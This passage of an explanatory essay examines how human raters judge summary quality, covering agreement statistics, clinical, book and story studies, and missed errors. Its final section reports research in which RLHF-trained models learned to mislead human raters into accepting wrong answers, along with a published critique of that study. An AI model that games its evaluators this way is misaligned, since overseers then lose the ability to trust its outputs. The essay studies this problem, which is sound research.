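Two workers marked each highlight, so the researchers could also measure how much their marks overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.34 for the longer descriptions, where workers raised more false alarms, and 0.28 for the shorter ones. The difference is small, but it would arise if workers took the shortcut of marking whatever was hard to find, because two people doing this will often mark the same words.

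Simpler questions may help. In an earlier dataset of hotel highlights, evaluators only had to say whether a highlight contained a hallucination, a contradiction, both or neither. Thirty people judged each highlight, and the researchers kept the 19 to 22 who passed an attention check. The check and the people also differed, so this is only a hint that the task matters as well as the worker.

### Physicians reading patient notes

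*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes a study with much better-prepared raters. Seven physicians judged summaries of 200 patients' records, using a form that covered nine qualities. Each summary covered the notes from three to five earlier visits, which typically totaled about 3,000 words. Senior physicians scored three cases and used them to train the raters, who then established agreement on three more before starting.

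The paper reports strong reliability, with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.867, but an alpha of only 0.575. Both figures describe the same scores, but the ICC estimates how reliable the average of several physicians' scores is, while alpha describes how well individual physicians agree. With an alpha of 0.575 and the five raters in the paper's reliability table, the average should have a reliability of 5α/(1 + 4α), or 0.87. A hospital can rely on the higher figure if it averages five physicians' scores, but not if it asks only one physician.

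| Quality | Alpha | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the notes properly | 0.765 | 0.947 |
| Succinct | 0.663 | 0.911 |
| Thorough | 0.421 | 0.793 |
| Accurate | 0.394 | 0.791 |
| Useful | 0.348 | 0.751 |
| Comprehensible | 0.146 | 0.500 |

The overall alpha is higher than the alpha for six of the eight qualities in the paper's table, probably because it pools them. Most summaries scored 5 for comprehensibility and about 3 for usefulness, so physicians' agreement that the summaries were clearer than they were useful raises the overall alpha. That agreement is little evidence of whether they could tell a useful summary from a useless one.

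An alpha of 0.394 for accuracy seems low for a question that raters can answer from the notes. This is partly because most summaries got 4 or 5. When scores hardly vary, chance agreement is high, so a few disagreements lower alpha a lot.

But the high scores are odd, because the researchers wanted summaries of varying quality and told the models to make mistakes such as inventing or omitting facts. Half the summaries came from two models that received only instructions of this kind, yet the median accuracy score was still 5. The models may have ignored the instructions, or the physicians may have missed the errors, and there is no way to tell which without a count of the errors in each summary.

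The physicians also worked quickly, with the less experienced ones taking a median of 11 minutes per evaluation, including reading. To finish notes and a summary of typical length in that time, they would have had to read about 300 words a minute, even if they spent no time answering the questions. Doctors are used to skimming notes and may do it well. But they disagreed more about thoroughness when the notes were longer, which would make sense if they were skimming, because it is hard to notice what a summary omits after only skimming the notes.

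Even at this pace, expert reading is expensive, which is why Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, then tested language models as judges of the same summaries. Expert raters can also be too familiar with a particular case. In another clinical study, *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, three clinicians rated each summary with access to the full simulated record, but the researchers excluded anyone who had written the notes or the summary. Already knowing the case could have kept those people from noticing gaps in the summary, as reading the post first could have for OpenAI's raters.

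### Scoring summaries or ranking them

If raters use a scale differently, ranking might be more reliable than scoring. In best-worst scaling, a rater sees several items and picks only the best and the worst. With four items, those two choices determine the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) found the method more reliable than scoring for judging how positive or negative a text is, given the same number of annotations.

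Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, tested ways of having crowd workers judge faithfulness. Mechanical Turk workers saw an article and four systems' summaries of it, and either scored each summary or picked the most and least faithful. The researchers used 100 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and 100 from the BBC. They also tried a longer scoring scale and a version of the ranking in which workers rated how far apart the best and worst summaries were.

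The table gives alpha for individual summaries, followed by a measure of whether two halves of the raters gave the four systems similar average scores (1 is a perfect correlation).

| Method | CNN and *Daily Mail* | BBC |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 5 | 0.04 / 0.46 | 0.22 / 0.93 |
| Scores from 1 to 10 | 0.13 / 0.51 | 0.30 / 0.95 |
| Best and worst | 0.16 / 0.88 | 0.25 / 0.90 |
| Best and worst, with size of gap | 0.29 / 0.92 | 0.31 / 0.93 |

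Ranking helped a lot on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles but made little difference on the BBC ones. Tang and colleagues attribute this to how much the summaries differed. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the four systems' average scores ranged only from 3.86 to 4.02, and many summaries got a 4 or a 5. On the BBC articles, one system scored half a point below the next, and raters could see that with any method. With only four systems, one bad system is enough to produce a high correlation between the two halves.

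The improvement on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles is hard to interpret. If all four summaries are faithful, a worker who has to name the least faithful one must choose on some other basis. Workers may have found small errors that they could ignore when using the scale, or they may have agreed on which summary read worst. Either would raise alpha, and the experiment had no independent count of errors to distinguish between them.

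### What screening selects for

Researchers screen raters in several ways, not all of which select for the same thing. A platform's approval rate is the weakest filter because it shows only that earlier clients accepted a person's work, perhaps without checking it. The crowd workers in *SummEval* had excellent approval records.

An attention check is a better way to screen workers than a method that depends on taste. For example, a summary that puts the Hudson River in Dubai is wrong whatever a worker's preferences. Excluding workers who fail the check removes some who answer without reading, but a worker who notices that error may still miss a wrong date.

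Many qualification tests instead compare a candidate's scores with those of the researchers or their chosen expert. This can exclude careful people with different tastes as well as careless ones, as in the 2026 experiment that favoured human-written summaries. Readers may then take the resulting high agreement (alpha) as evidence that the annotators were careful.

Training can bring raters' judgements closer together. OpenAI's training brought its raters closer to its researchers' judgements, and physicians in another study trained on cases that three senior colleagues had scored. That study found no significant difference between junior and senior raters, but the comparison covered only 48 summaries, and both groups had learned the same standard.

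The problem remains when researchers use experts and skip the test. The scores Fabbri and colleagues recommend come from three people who had all written about summarisation. Other researchers have since used *SummEval* to check many automatic judges, so those three people's idea of relevance has had a lot of influence.

### Low agreement as noise and as real difference

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023) argue in *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* that some disagreement reflects real differences between readers. Screening, training and second rounds are all based on the assumption that disagreement is noise, which a better design would remove.

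The researchers first asked crowd workers to choose between summaries by GPT-3.5 and by smaller models. The workers had passed qualification tests and had experience judging summaries, but their agreement, measured by alpha, was only 0.064. The researchers worried about the quality of these judgments, so they carefully judged summaries of 50 articles themselves, across seven pairs of systems. Their own alpha was 0.044, and they chose the same answer 55% of the time.

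Some results were clear despite that average. When the experts compared GPT-3.5 with a model trained on the old highlights, the majority preferred GPT-3.5 for 48 of the 50 articles. They split when both summaries were good, and their written explanations show why. For one article about a prison sentence, GPT-3.5's summary had extra details about the prison and the prisoner. Two experts had evidently read the summaries closely, but one found these details redundant and chose the other summary, while the other found them informative and preferred GPT-3.5's.

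Liu, Shi and colleagues accept that a more constrained procedure might raise agreement, but warn that such agreement can be "artificial" and fail to reflect the range of human preferences.

The agreement rate can't show whether workers disagree because some are guessing or because they have different preferences. Suppose workers must say whether the Harwick article supports the claim that Denby will get a new pool. If 24% check and answer correctly, and the rest guess at random, 62% of answers will be right and two workers will agree 53% of the time. Now suppose workers choose between two accurate summaries, one of which mentions the free bus and the other the vote count. If everyone reads carefully and 62% prefer the one with the bus, two workers will again agree 53% of the time.

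Screening is the right response to the first case. Extra votes would also help, since a majority of 25 such workers would be right about 89% of the time. In the second case, a researcher who prefers to read about the bus could screen for people who agree and raise agreement to 100%, but this would only hide the 38% of readers who want to know how the council voted.

Low agreement is therefore best treated as noise when the source or the summary settles the question. Such questions include whether the article supports a claim, whether a summary contains a given fact (where Liu, Fabbri and colleagues' raters reached an alpha of 0.75) and whether a sentence repeats itself. The accuracy of a medical summary should be among them too, so the physicians' 0.394 is a reason to check harder rather than a sign of legitimate differences of opinion. For the older hotel dataset, Schmidtová and colleagues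 instead treat the share of people who see a hallucination as a signal. That makes sense for a vague phrase that could be read two ways, but not for a claim the source settles, such as the one about the Hudson River.

The other reading of disagreement fits overall preference between two good summaries, so the split between judges is worth reporting. The low agreement figures from Liu, Shi and colleagues concern this kind of preference. They did not ask anyone to rate factual consistency because they had seen few serious errors, so their warning is no reason to accept disagreement about facts.

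Relevance and coverage fall in between. Everyone can agree that a summary of the Harwick story must mention the closure, but a swimmer also needs to know about the bus, while someone who follows the council needs to know about the vote. Some of this disagreement goes away once raters know who the summary is for, but some may remain. The physicians knew exactly who would use the summaries, yet they were unanimous for only 8.5% of 117 summaries when judging whether the notes gave any opportunity to combine information and draw something new from it.

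Asking raters to repeat their judgements would help to separate settled preferences from guesses, because a rater with a settled preference should give much the same answer a week later. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks contain no such data for human raters. Tang and colleagues did collect some, by having 43 workers repeat 860 judgements of faithfulness after a week. Scores on the 5-point scale moved by 0.92 on average, whereas two scores drawn at random from the whole scale would differ by 1.6 on average. The articles had not changed, so much of the disagreement about faithfulness in that experiment was probably noise. Even consistent scores would not have proved the workers right, since someone who marks every hard-to-find fact as an error could do the same a week later.

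## Books and stories too long for a rater to check

A rater can read a news article in a few minutes, but OpenAI's raters needed more than 12 hours to read a book. A rater given a novel beside its summary can make little practical use of the source, which is one reason the scores for web novels in the 2026 comparison are hard to interpret. Some researchers have cut books into pieces short enough for a rater to read, and others have hired people who had already read the book.

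### A book in 200 pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues wanted to train a book summariser on human preferences, as OpenAI had done with Reddit posts, without paying someone to read a book for every judgement. A program split each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and a GPT-3 model summarised each passage. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. After about two more rounds, a single summary of the book remained.

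Raters compared pairs of summaries from individual steps. Reading a passage took them about 2.5 minutes, and comparing two summaries of it took another 1.5. Wu and colleagues estimate that reading a whole book and writing a summary takes over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks.

At each step, raters judged the summary only against the text the model had just summarised. In the first round this was a passage from the book, but in later rounds it was a set of machine-written summaries. Suppose the Harwick story were a passage in a novel, and the model had condensed it into Summary A, including the error about a new pool in Denby. The rater in the next round would see Summary A but not the passage. They would accept a combined summary that repeated the error, and mark down one that correctly mentioned a bus, because the bus isn't in Summary A.

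Raters in the first round had the original text of a passage, but not the rest of the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, the main character receives a request for her hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given little more than the passage and wrote that someone was asking for "her hand in marriage". A rater with the same passage has no good reason to object. The rater also can't know that a small detail will matter 300 pages later, as in a detective story, or that many small details add up to a love affair.

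Wu and colleagues would have preferred raters to judge each summary against the full section of the book it covered, using the lower-level summaries as an aid. They chose the simpler arrangement partly because their models could process only about 2,000 tokens at once. They suggest that raters could otherwise have gone back to the book whenever the summaries were contradictory or confusing. The new pool in Denby is neither, so it would have given raters no such reason to check.

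Raters agreed less when the summaries they were working from were less coherent, so the choices from later rounds were noisier. Wu and colleagues list this among several possible reasons why training on every round did no better than training on the first part of each book, though they say they have no good explanation for why their last model got worse.

### Readers who had finished the book

To test the finished system, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website for readers. They paid two raters to read each book and write a summary. Each rater then scored the models' summaries and the other rater's summary from 1 to 7.

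The human-written summaries scored much higher on average. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15% got a 5. Scores for whole books were significantly lower than for any of the individual steps. Although those models are now outdated, this result still matters for anyone who evaluates a long task in pieces.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up from round to round. Suppose in each round 95% of the claims in a summary are true to its input. Raters at every level who compare a summary with its input will find it 95% accurate, but after four rounds only 0.95⁴ of the claims, or about 81%, are true to the book, unless later rounds happen to drop the false ones.

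People who had read the book could also spot large mistakes that read smoothly. In Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, a girl called Finn dies in a car crash and watches over her family and her best friend, Mo. One of the model's summaries describes the crash as "killing Mo". Readers gave that summary 1.5 out of 7 for accuracy and 3 for coherence. Other readers complained that a summary of *A Promised Land*, Barack Obama's memoir of his first term, never mentioned that he was president.

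These raters had weaknesses too. They scored each summary as a whole, from memory of a book that had taken them 12 hours to read, and were not required to check individual statements. They also knew the plot, so they could not read a summary as a newcomer would, whereas OpenAI's raters in 2020 had read summaries before seeing the post. The two readers of a book agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the models' summaries was better, but both may have overlooked the same errors.

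### Twenty-six books, claim by claim

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided paying for reading time by hiring people who had already read a recent book for pleasure. They recruited 14 native English speakers through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and bought 26 of the books those people listed. The books averaged about 121,000 tokens, and most were romances, thrillers and fantasy novels. The researchers wanted books from 2023 or 2024 so that the models would not have seen them in training, though the list includes one from 2020 and one from 2022.

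Five language models summarised each book. GPT-4 then broke the summaries into 3,158 short claims that each made sense on their own. A reader labelled each claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, gave a reason, and quoted evidence from the book where possible. Readers could search the full text. Checking the five summaries of a book took about 11 hours, or roughly five minutes per claim, and paid $200.

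The table shows the share of each model's claims that readers put in each of the three main categories, and the share of its summaries that they criticised for leaving out something important. All five models date from early 2024 or before, so the scores are now of historical interest.

| Model | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Summaries with omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 7% | 2% | 52% |
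| GPT-4 | 78% | 16% | 5% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 12% | 8% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 13% | 11% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 69% | 17% | 11% | 65% |

A score of 91% looks good for a single claim but less good for a summary. Claude 3 Opus's summaries contained about 23 claims each, so on average two of them were not fully faithful. According to the paper's appendix, readers found only four of the 130 summaries faithful throughout, and none of the four was by Claude 3 Opus. (The main text gives the number as five.)

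Kim and colleagues sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by subject and by how a reader could refute them. About 39% misdescribed the state of a character or relationship, and 32% misdescribed an event. The book directly contradicted 37% of the claims. To refute 50%, the reader had to combine several pieces of evidence or infer the answer from what the book did not contain. In one summary of the novel *Yellowface*, a character's mother confronts the narrator about a stolen manuscript. The reader rejected this claim because the mother never does so in the book. No single passage proves that, so a rater who searched the text for the two names would have to read every scene that came up.

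Some claims in a summary concern the book as a whole. One summary described a story as non-linear and full of flashbacks, when it is largely linear. About 11% of the unfaithful claims were general in this way. Readers often knew at once whether such a claim was right but struggled to find a quotation, and one commented that an accurate citation would be the entire book. Kim and colleagues also report that the quotations readers did find often gave too little context for anyone else to settle the claim, so someone checking a reader's work needs to have read the book too.

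This makes the readers hard to check. Kim and colleagues found a second reader for only two of the books. Those readers gave the same label as the first readers to 105 of 115 claims, or 91%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does, was 0.62. If the only labels had been faithful and faulty, and both readers had marked the same number of claims as faulty, those figures would mean that each marked about 15 claims as faulty, with 10 in common. Each would then have marked as faithful about a third of the claims that the other marked as faulty.

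Readers were at least consistent in their labels. The researchers examined 46 cases in which the first and last summaries a reader judged made the same claim in different words, and the reader gave both versions the same label every time. This rules out careless guessing, but a reader who misremembered a scene could still give the same wrong label twice.

Breaking a summary into claims can't reveal what the summary leaves out, so readers reported omissions in general comments instead. Depending on the model, between a third and two thirds of summaries lacked key events. Readers also found that at least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much weight to the ending, which would not lower a claim-by-claim score if every claim about the ending were true.

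### Coherence without the book

Raters can judge whether a book summary makes sense without the book, which is much less work than checking its accuracy. *BooookScore* (2023) took this approach with summaries of newly published books. People marked places where a summary was incoherent, and the researchers used the resulting list of error types to build an automatic score that doesn't need the book either.

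The false scene in the *Yellowface* summary would pass this test, since a confrontation over a stolen manuscript makes sense. A coherence score can also influence which systems people build. *BooookScore* reports that merging summaries of separate parts, much as Wu and colleagues did, gives more coherent results than updating one running summary, but may lose detail. Kim and colleagues chose merging for its coherence, and their readers then complained about omissions more than almost anything else. They didn't test the running summary, so it's unclear whether merging caused the omissions.

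### Smaller units and fewer of them

*FABLES* took the idea of checking small units from *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023). *LongEval* surveyed 162 papers that evaluated systems on datasets with summaries of at least 150 words, and found that 73% did no human evaluation of those long summaries. Of the 44 papers that did, 37 had raters judge each summary as a whole, and only 12 of the 44 reported how well raters agreed.

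To find out whether smaller units would help, they compared the two approaches on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. The sources in these datasets average about 5,200 and 3,100 words, which is long for a rater but far short of a book. In one approach, raters scored the whole summary. In the other, they judged each clause or similar unit as supported or not, and the summary's score was

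faithfulness = supported units / all units

The standard deviation between raters of the same summary fell from 18.5 points out of 100 to 6.8 for the stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the biomedical papers. Both approaches ranked the systems the same way, but the scores built from small units gave more precise estimates for the same number of summaries.

Some of this improvement comes from averaging many judgements, which lets mistakes cancel out. Suppose a summary has 20 units and each rater gets one judgement in ten wrong at random. The standard deviation of the raters' scores is then 100 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 20), or about 6.7 points. Raters can therefore produce similar totals while each makes about two mistakes per summary, and not necessarily the same two. For the stories, the whole-summary scores also came from different raters, because Krishna and colleagues took those scores from an earlier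 project. A small spread makes it easier to compare systems, but it doesn't show that raters found the errors.

The same distinction applies to their proposal to save time by having each rater judge only a random sample of the units. With half the units, the ranking of summaries stayed close to the ranking from all of them (Kendall's tau was 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings), though scores varied more between raters. Judging half the units is enough for a rough score, but not when one false claim would do harm, as in a patient's record. A rater who checks half the units has a 50% chance of skipping that claim. Three raters with independently chosen random halves would all skip it 12.5% of the time, even though together they would do more work than one rater who checked everything.

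Krishna and colleagues also tried highlighting the source sentences that seemed to match each part of the summary. This helped only when the summary copied heavily or was mostly correct. But raters most need help with false claims, which may have no matching sentence to highlight.

### Stories short enough to read

Raters might miss errors in book summaries because books are long. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) ruled out length as an explanation by using 32 amateur stories from Reddit, which averaged 767 words. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote 96 summaries, three per story.

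They first compared groups of raters on the simple question of whether each summary was consistent with its story. Workers on Mechanical Turk called 97% of the summaries faithful, and freelancers from Upwork called 64% faithful. When the researchers did the same task, they called only 45% faithful. They stopped using Mechanical Turk and then judged the summaries in three ways:

- **Sentence by sentence.** Three Upwork freelancers labelled every sentence and explained any error. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them marked the same sentence.
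- **Experts.** Three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole and discussed their disagreements until they all gave the same answer. Before discussion, all three had agreed on only 46% of the summaries.
- **With suggestions.** Three other freelancers judged each summary after reading possible errors that GPT-4 had proposed.

The freelancers who worked sentence by sentence had a kappa of 0.85, which most researchers would regard as excellent. Subbiah and colleagues, who point out that people usually take labels with such high agreement as the truth, instead merged the results. They counted a summary as unfaithful if either these freelancers or the experts had marked it that way. They also reviewed the summaries that only the freelancers with suggestions had marked, and counted those with real errors as unfaithful. In total, they labeled 60 of the 96 summaries unfaithful.

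| Procedure | Marked as unfaithful | Unfaithful in the final labels | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence by sentence | 35 | 35 | 25 |
| Experts | 43 | 43 | 17 |
| With suggestions | 65 | 50 | 10 |

According to the paper's text, the sentence-by-sentence method found two thirds of the errors, but the paper's tables give 35 of 60, or 58%. Errors turned up in 20 summaries under all three procedures, in 28 under two, and in 12 under only one. Even these counts overstate the overlap, because two procedures could mark the same summary for different errors.

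Even raters who have read the whole story can accept a summary's incorrect version of it. Subbiah and colleagues describe the missed errors as easy to overlook but obvious once pointed out. In one story, a man rejects the main character's advances and his husband then calls her "Karen". In the summary, the same man does both, and only the freelancers with suggestions caught the error. In another story, a terrier misunderstands "I'll see you tomorrow" and decides that its name is Tomorrow. Only the experts noticed that the summary simply gives Tomorrow as its name.

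The voting rule explains some of the misses, since an error that only one freelancer spotted did not count, but it probably doesn't explain all of them. Of the 35 unfaithful summaries that the freelancers caught sentence by sentence, all three had marked the same sentence in 14 and only two had in the other 21. If each freelancer notices every error independently and with the same probability, that ratio implies a probability of two thirds. A majority of three would then catch about 74% of unfaithful summaries, so 35 catches would imply about 47 in total, but the final labels contain 60. Some errors were evidently much harder to see than others, and the freelancers tended to miss the same ones, so they could agree often and still miss many errors.

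The final labels may be incomplete too. The number of unfaithful summaries can be estimated the way biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake, from how many are caught twice. The experts caught 24 of the 35 summaries that the freelancers had caught sentence by sentence, or 69%. If the 43 they caught in total were also 69% of all unfaithful summaries, there would be about 63. That is close to 60, but the method assumes the two groups' catches are independent. Some errors are hard for everyone to catch, so the true number is probably higher.

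It could also be lower, because the researchers accepted every mark from the sentence-by-sentence freelancers. For 11 of those summaries, the experts had read the story, discussed any disagreements and settled on "faithful". In the merged labels, all 11 count as oversights by the experts. This seems reasonable for errors that are clear once explained, and the researchers did read and merge the explanations. But the table could not have shown a false alarm from either group.

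### Labels that assume mistakes

Some newer projects design their procedures on the assumption that annotators will miss things. For *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), annotators labelled each sentence of a summary. Finding the relevant evidence in the source took the most time, so the researchers added a tool that pointed to likely passages. A second annotator reviewed each label, and five language models then judged most of the sentences. Annotators rechecked any label that differed from a model's judgment. This process cannot catch an error that the annotators and all the models miss.

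*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) also gave annotators an assistant made of several language models to help them make fewer mistakes. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* cites this work for the claim that standard annotation procedures underestimate error rates. For the Reddit stories, the share of unfaithful summaries is 36% according to sentence-by-sentence labels alone and 63% according to the merged labels.

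Other researchers still treat a person's labels as correct when they test a program. *Averaging Bias* (2026) had an annotator label 492 sentences from 100 summaries, and counted each difference between a language model's labels and the annotator's as the model's error. The most accurate model's labels differed from the annotator's on about 10% to 14% of sentences. If the annotator missed errors as often as the freelancers did with the Reddit stories, the model would have been right about some of those sentences.

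Missed errors distort comparisons between systems more when raters miss a larger share for some systems than for others, which may have happened with the Reddit stories. With the sentence-by-sentence labels, 15 of the older models' 33 summaries were unfaithful, and all three freelancers had caught 9 of the 15. For the newer models, 20 of 63 were unfaithful, and all three had caught only 5. The newer models summarised different and longer stories, which may account for some of the difference. But if their errors were harder to see, the labels made the newer models look better than they were.

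## Does training on human approval make errors harder to notice?

The newer models' errors in the Reddit stories may have been harder to see, but that comparison can't show why. To find out whether training on human approval is responsible, researchers need to compare the same model before and after that training and count the errors raters miss in each version.

The missed errors matter because reported errors can fall when a model makes fewer errors or when raters miss a larger share of them. Suppose a model makes 20 false claims in 100 summaries and raters catch 10. After training, it makes 12 and raters catch 3. The model makes 40% fewer false claims, but the raters would report a 70% fall. They would also miss 9 false claims, compared with 10 before.

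### Confident wording

Training on human approval could make errors harder to notice if raters tend to overlook them in a certain style of writing. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested two aspects of style, assertiveness and complexity. They gave five language models hidden instructions to write cautiously, assertively, simply or in complex language, and also collected outputs without these instructions. Crowd workers recruited through Prolific marked errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers then carefully marked a sample of 300 themselves.

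Only one of the three tasks was summarising news articles. The other two were writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. The paper doesn't report results separately for each task, so it's unclear how well they apply to summaries.

Workers saw the whole prompt, including the article when there was one. They marked an "inconsistency" if the output misrepresented something in the prompt, which for a summary is a failure of faithfulness. They marked a factual error if the output contained a false claim about the world, and their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The table shows the share of outputs with each kind of error, excluding refusals.

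| Instruction | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: crowd | Inconsistencies: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The crowd reported far fewer errors of both kinds than the researchers did. It reported factual errors about three times as often in cautious outputs as in assertive ones, while the researchers found them half as often in cautious outputs as in assertive ones. Complexity affected the crowd's reports of factual errors less than assertiveness did.

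The crowd's low figures partly reflect how the researchers combined the workers' marks. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, four workers marked each output and the most common answer counted, with a tie counting as half an error. An error that only one worker noticed was therefore not counted. If the same rule applied here, and workers noticed errors independently and raised no false alarms, each worker would have noticed about 30% of the factual errors in ordinary outputs, 55% in cautious ones and 18% in assertive ones. The rule exaggerates how many errors workers missed, but they would still have missed most of those in ordinary and assertive outputs.

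Workers didn't have much time to look for errors. They earned 60p for checking a pair of outputs, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes, including any searches.

The effect of assertiveness is less certain than the size of the shortfall. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 6 factual errors in 48 cautious outputs, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. The gap between crowd and researchers was about 17 points wider for assertive outputs than for cautious ones, with a margin of error of about 15 points. It was only 6 points wider for assertive outputs than for ordinary ones, with a similar margin. The data suggest that raters trust assertive text more than cautious text, but don't establish that making ordinary text more assertive hides its errors.

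The instructions also changed the content of the outputs, not only the wording. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be false, and 24% of them were refusals, compared with 3.5% of ordinary outputs. Cautious wording can also change whether a claim is false. "The council will build a new pool in Denby" contradicts the Harwick article, but "the council may be planning something for swimmers in Denby" is too vague to contradict it. A cleaner test would state the same false claim in both styles.

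### What an overall score picks up

In the earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues compared error marks with overall preference for 900 outputs from the same three tasks. One group of workers marked the outputs for ten kinds of error, and another scored them from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a request lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less.

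The researchers conclude that preference scores under-represent factual accuracy and faithfulness. Workers may have cared about errors more than this suggests, because the regression relied on the first group's marks. If that group missed as many errors as the crowd did in the later experiment, many outputs it marked as correct were wrong, which would make errors seem to matter less than they did. The reason makes little difference to someone training a model on the scores, though, because a score that barely falls when a claim is false gives the model little incentive to avoid false claims.

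Asking about errors separately didn't entirely solve the problem either. The researchers included some outputs that the model had written for a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Their general impression of an output seems to have affected their answers to specific questions, as it did for the crowd workers in *SummEval*.

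The workers who marked errors also gave overall scores, and these matched the errors more closely than the other group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues take this as evidence that checking for errors changes people's overall preferences. If so, that would support the idea that raters in the 2026 comparison ranked human-written summaries higher because they had scored each quality first. But a person's error marks should match their own overall score better than someone else's score, whether or not marking errors influenced how they scored.

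Overall scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), so training on such scores could plausibly make models more assertive. Llama 2 was trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, while Command was tuned on preference scores by another method. At a given quality score, Llama 2 was more assertive. The two models differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence, and the researchers call it preliminary.

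### Raters' errors before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of preference training that OpenAI used for its summaries. Its text task was answering questions about long passages, so it applies to summaries only by analogy.

Each question had two possible answers. The model chose one and argued for it, and a rater decided which answer was right. The researchers knew the correct answers because three to five people had already worked on each question without a time limit.

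The raters were 35 freelancers from Upwork, all native English speakers with experience of reading and answering questions. The researchers had hired 45 and dropped those who did very badly in a trial round, particularly if they just agreed with the model. Raters had the passage on screen and three minutes to decide. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, so raters could only skim or search, since reading one in full would have required more than 1,200 words a minute.

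The model was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which had learned to imitate human answers and arguments. The researchers trained it further with two reward models, used separately. One was a general model trained on people's choices between chatbot responses on the website Chatbot Arena, and the other was trained on people's judgements of arguments about questions like these. They also ran a programming experiment, in which 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The reward in that experiment depended on whether the program passed two simple tests, which stood in for the tests people tend to write.

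| | General reward | Question-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' judgements that were wrong, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' correctness, although raters approved more of their outputs. The last row comes closest to measuring whether errors became harder to notice, because it covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. A change in the number of errors therefore can't explain the rise in that row.

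That row is based on roughly 100 questions for each reward, because the researchers sampled about equal numbers of right and wrong answers. At that sample size, a rise of 24 points has a margin of error of about 13 points. Most raters made more errors after training, 71% with the question-specific reward and 76% with the general one. Raters used the full three minutes in both conditions, so they were probably not just trying less hard.

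Before the model was trained, the raters were wrong about 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After it was trained with the question-specific reward, they did worse than guessing. The model's arguments more than cancelled the small advantage that the raters had initially gained from access to the passage.

The effect could be larger or smaller for summaries. A summary doesn't usually argue for its claims, so it has less room to persuade. But these raters knew which claim to check and could see the only alternative, whereas someone reading a summary has to work out which of its many claims might be wrong.

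### What the reward model could see

The raters had the passage, but the reward model did not. The paper lists the question-specific reward model's input as the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, and does not mention the passage. Like a rater without the source text, the reward model could therefore respond to how convincing an argument sounded but could not directly check whether the answer was right.

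Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and argue that much of the effect may come from major bugs in the set-up. One of their two main objections is the missing passage, which they say affected both reward models. The other is that the model being trained usually couldn't see enough of the passage either, because the code kept only about the first 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 89% of these shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question.

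A model in this position can't learn to answer most questions correctly, and its reward doesn't depend on correctness, so it can only learn to argue better for a guess. When the critics repeated the training, their models answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, either A or B. They found less severe cuts in the programming experiment, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were incomplete.

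The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They said they had left out the passage to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and that earlier experiments had also used judges without full access. They added that training software commonly cuts texts short, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. The critics answered that judges in the earlier experiments had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the paper had not mentioned these design choices.

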